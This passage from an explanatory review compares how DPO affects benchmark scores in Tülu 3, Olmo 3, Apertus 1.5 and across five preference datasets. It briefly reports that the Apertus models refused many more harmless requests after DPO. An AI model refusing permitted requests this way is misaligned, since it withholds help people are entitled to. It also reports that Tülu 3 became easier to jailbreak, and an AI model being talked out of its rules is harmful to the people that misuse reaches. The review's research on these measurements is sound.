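| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

DPO raised the average by about 4 points at both sizes, and AlpacaEval accounts for roughly half of that. The main decline was in safety, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. On one set of these, the 8B model's score fell from 88.3 to 69.7. A later 405B version also lost 3.5 points on MATH after DPO, then gained 7.4 from RLVR.

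The developers chose their data and settings by looking at these benchmarks, so the scores could be flattering. They therefore kept other benchmarks aside and didn't look at the results while developing the models. This tests whether the developers' decisions overfit the benchmarks, which is a different question from whether a model overfits its preference pairs. For each of five skills, they compared one development benchmark with one unseen benchmark. The averages were:

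| Model and benchmarks | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, development | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| 8B, unseen | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| 70B, development | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 70B, unseen | 41.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

On average, the gain from DPO did carry over, but the individual skills varied a lot. These are the changes from SFT to DPO, in points:

| Skill (development benchmark, unseen benchmark) | 8B: development | Unseen | 70B: development | Unseen |
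|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard, AGIEval) | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Coding (HumanEval, BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Almost none of the large gain in mathematics carried over to the DeepMind problems. Lambert and colleagues mainly blame formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The models kept using it on the DeepMind problems, where it disrupted their reasoning and the automatic marking.

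The 70B model's average gain on unseen benchmarks also depends heavily on coding. Without coding, it would be about 1.5 points instead of 3.4. BigCodeBench had only 148 problems, so a rise of 10.8 points means the model solved 16 more.

The result for instruction following is more encouraging, at least at 8B. Some of the preference data used the same kinds of constraint as IFEval, such as a required number of paragraphs, but DPO also helped with the 52 new constraints in IFEval-OOD. The final 8B model still scored only 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, compared with 82.4 on IFEval. There was no unseen safety benchmark, so the fall in safety could not be checked in the same way.

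### Why the Tülu team chose DPO

Before choosing a method, the team tested several on an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7, using UltraFeedback as the preference data. Only two of the 11 runs beat the SFT model, and both used length-normalised DPO. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2, the two PPO runs 54.5 and 55.5, and the two SimPO runs 51.8 and 52.9.

Training settings affected scores more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on the settings. In two runs that differed only in the number of epochs, it scored 57.3 after one epoch and 53.4 after three. Zephyr, by contrast, had improved with longer training.

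The team later ran PPO on the same prompts as DPO, using a reward model trained on the same preferences. PPO scored slightly lower on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team hadn't tuned the reward model and acknowledged that more tuning might have put PPO ahead. PPO did come out ahead in Ivison and colleagues' comparison at the same institute. The team chose DPO largely because it needed less compute, so their choice is weak evidence that DPO produces better models.

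They also dropped online DPO after a short trial. When they applied it to a model already trained with ordinary DPO, the GSM8K score barely changed and the MATH score fell.

### DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

The institute kept the same order of stages for its next models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report gains at every stage for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons step by step before answering. They say they included DPO because it improved reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and because it prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

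The Tülu 3 experiments give the second reason some support. RLVR reached the same training reward on GSM8K whether it started from an SFT model or a DPO model, but the SFT model moved further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test scores.

Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs contrast a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, such as Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B in Lambert's example. The idea, called delta learning, is that the gap between the answers matters more than the quality of either one. If that is right, DPO can use answers that would be of little use as SFT examples.

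For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, the developers also used DPO to encourage shorter answers, selecting some of the preference pairs for brevity. The model stayed concise through the reinforcement learning that followed.

According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7B Instruct model was trained with SFT on about 2.2 million examples, then with DPO on about 260,000 pairs that included new multi-turn conversations. Because the data changed along with the method, a higher score after DPO could come from the new data as well as from the DPO loss.

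### DPO after reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe open models from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. They put DPO after RLVR. The 8B model then had a short final stage called SDPO, which trained it to follow the project's published charter of values. The team used a large set of development benchmarks and six held-out ones that they never consulted when choosing checkpoints:

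| Model and benchmarks | SFT | RLVR | DPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, development | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| 8B, held-out | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| 70B, development | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 | Not used |
| 70B, held-out | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 | Not used |

DPO added 5.5 and 5.9 points on the development benchmarks but only 2.4 and 0.7 on the held-out ones. This looks like overfitting to the development benchmarks, but some of DPO's largest gains were in chat, tool use and following the charter, which the held-out benchmarks don't measure.

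The 70B result also depends heavily on one test. After DPO, that model scored 0.1 points higher on GSM8K but 3.8 points lower on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the same test. That drop alone lowered the held-out average by 0.6 points, almost as much as the whole gain.

The team ran DPO with the models' optional thinking mode switched off, but scores also rose with it switched on, which is a better sign of generalisation. The development averages rose by 4.2 points at 8B and 6.6 at 70B, and the held-out averages by 1.6 and 2.9.

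DPO lowered HumanEval scores by about 3 points at both sizes, and the 70B model's score on BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning problems, fell from 75.2 to 66.7. Both models also refused many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. But Tülu 3 became easier to jailbreak after DPO, so DPO's effect on a model's caution seems to depend on the preference data.

Xu and colleagues also compared online and offline DPO from the same intermediate 8B SFT model:

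| Training | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO kept more of its gain on the held-out benchmarks (2.7 of 3.2 points) than offline DPO did (1.5 of 2.6). This fits the earlier evidence that fresh answers help, though the table lists only one score per method. The final 8B model used online DPO alone, because on later checkpoints it did as well as the mixture and was simpler to run. At 70B, online DPO alone made the answers short and brittle, so the team ran offline DPO first.

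DPO's contribution can also be narrow. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO versions of models trained for formal logical reasoning. At 4B, both versions solved 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 were solved only by the DPO version and 8 only by the SFT version. DPO more clearly improved reliability, raising the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points at 27B.

### One SFT model, five preference datasets

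Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, measured how much the gain from DPO depends on the preference data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B SFT on the Tülu 3 examples, then trained each with DPO on five public datasets, using the same settings throughout. One of the datasets has the same name as the ORPO method, but the loss was DPO every time. These are the averages over 14 benchmarks:

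| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

DPO raised the average every time, by 0.1 to 3.9 points for Llama and by 0.5 to 3.0 for Qwen. But a higher average sometimes came with a large drop on one benchmark. The code dataset raised Llama's coding score on HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Qwen's coding score rose by a similar amount with no drop on ARC-Challenge.

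TuluDPO had an advantage with Llama because the Tülu team had built it for a Llama model with the same SFT data. But it also came first with Qwen, so that advantage can't fully explain its ranking. The datasets also differ in size, and the same settings may suit some better than others.

Label quality may be another reason for the differences. In every dataset except the code one, a separate reward model scored the response labelled as preferred higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches will be errors in the reward model's scores. But Djuhera and colleagues filtered and combined the five datasets by several measures of quality, and the resulting dataset was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better scores on key benchmarks.

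### What the stage scores leave open

The order of the stages affects how much each one appears to add, because when two stages can improve the same skill, the later one has less left to improve. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO came first and added 8.3 points on IFEval, and RLVR then added 1.3. In Apertus 8B, RLVR came first and added 5.6, and DPO then added 3.8.

Developers also publish the recipe that worked best, which can inflate its reported gain. If 60 settings are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of half a point, the best will look about 1.2 points better than it is. The Apertus team ran a 60-setting search for ordinary DPO on their previous 8B model, and the ten best runs beat SFT by 3.5 to 4.1 points. Luck alone is unlikely to explain gains that large, but it could explain the order of the ten. Held-out benchmarks reduce this problem because the developers didn't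 use them to choose the recipe.

A team can also omit a training stage because of a mistake. The Apertus team left SDPO out of the 70B model because it seemed to damage the model's mathematics. After the release, they traced the damage to a mismatch between the tokeniser settings in the DPO and SDPO runs. With the mismatch fixed, SDPO trained stably.

The stage scores for Tülu 3 and Apertus 1.5 also lack the control that Zephyr's developers ran, in which a second round of SFT replaced DPO. Other researchers could run it, because the developers of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 have released the model from each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) already uses those checkpoints to track how each step of post-training changes a model.

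Much less is public about the leading commercial models. Djuhera and colleagues note that most frontier developers don't disclose their preference pairs. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, suspects that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance than DPO. He calls DPO a path to a good model "but not to the best model", and thinks it helps most in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many other models. He offers these as hypotheses, and we can't test them with the published stage scores because those come from the recipes in which DPO worked.
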